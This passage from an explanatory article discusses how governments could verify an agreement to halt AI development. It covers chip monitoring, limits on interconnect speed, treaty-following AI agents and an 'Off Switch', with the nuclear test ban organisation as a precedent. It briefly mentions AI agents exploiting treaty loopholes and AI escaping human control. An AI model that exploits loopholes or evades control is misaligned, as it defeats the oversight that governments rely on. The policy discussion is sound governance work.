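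The harder task is to check what the chips are doing without learning a company's secrets. Rerunning part of the declared work, as the MIRI draft allows, would require a data centre that both governments trust, and none exists. Scher and Thiergart say work on such a centre must start early, as must work on stronger protection for model weights and on chips that can run finished models but not train new ones.

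They are more hopeful about limiting connection speeds, another method in the MIRI draft. For example, engineers could give a group of 128 chips fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, so it is a good candidate for the first weeks after an emergency. Engineers should still test it beforehand against a team trying to cheat.

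AI might eventually do some of the enforcement. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that refuse any instruction that would violate a chosen treaty. This is partly a response to the worry that AI agents could find and exploit loopholes faster than diplomats can close them. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably make something similar work for systems like those of 2024, but that doing so for much more capable systems may be extremely difficult. A government would also need proof that its rival was using treaty-following agents.

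Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the full set of technical, legal and institutional means for halting AI development an "Off Switch". They want governments to build it before deciding whether to use it, and think even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want the option. But a government that can halt AI development can also use that power against political opponents or foreign competitors. The monitoring part would still be useful under almost any agreement, including one that only required countries to report accidents.

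The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is a precedent for building the verification system first. The treaty has never entered into force, but since 1997 its signatories have funded an organisation in Vienna to prepare for it. That organisation now runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and its sensors detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. If the remaining required states ever ratify, most of the monitoring system will already be working. Governments could fund a small AI verification centre in the same way, with American and Chinese engineers testing inspection methods on chips that hold no secrets.
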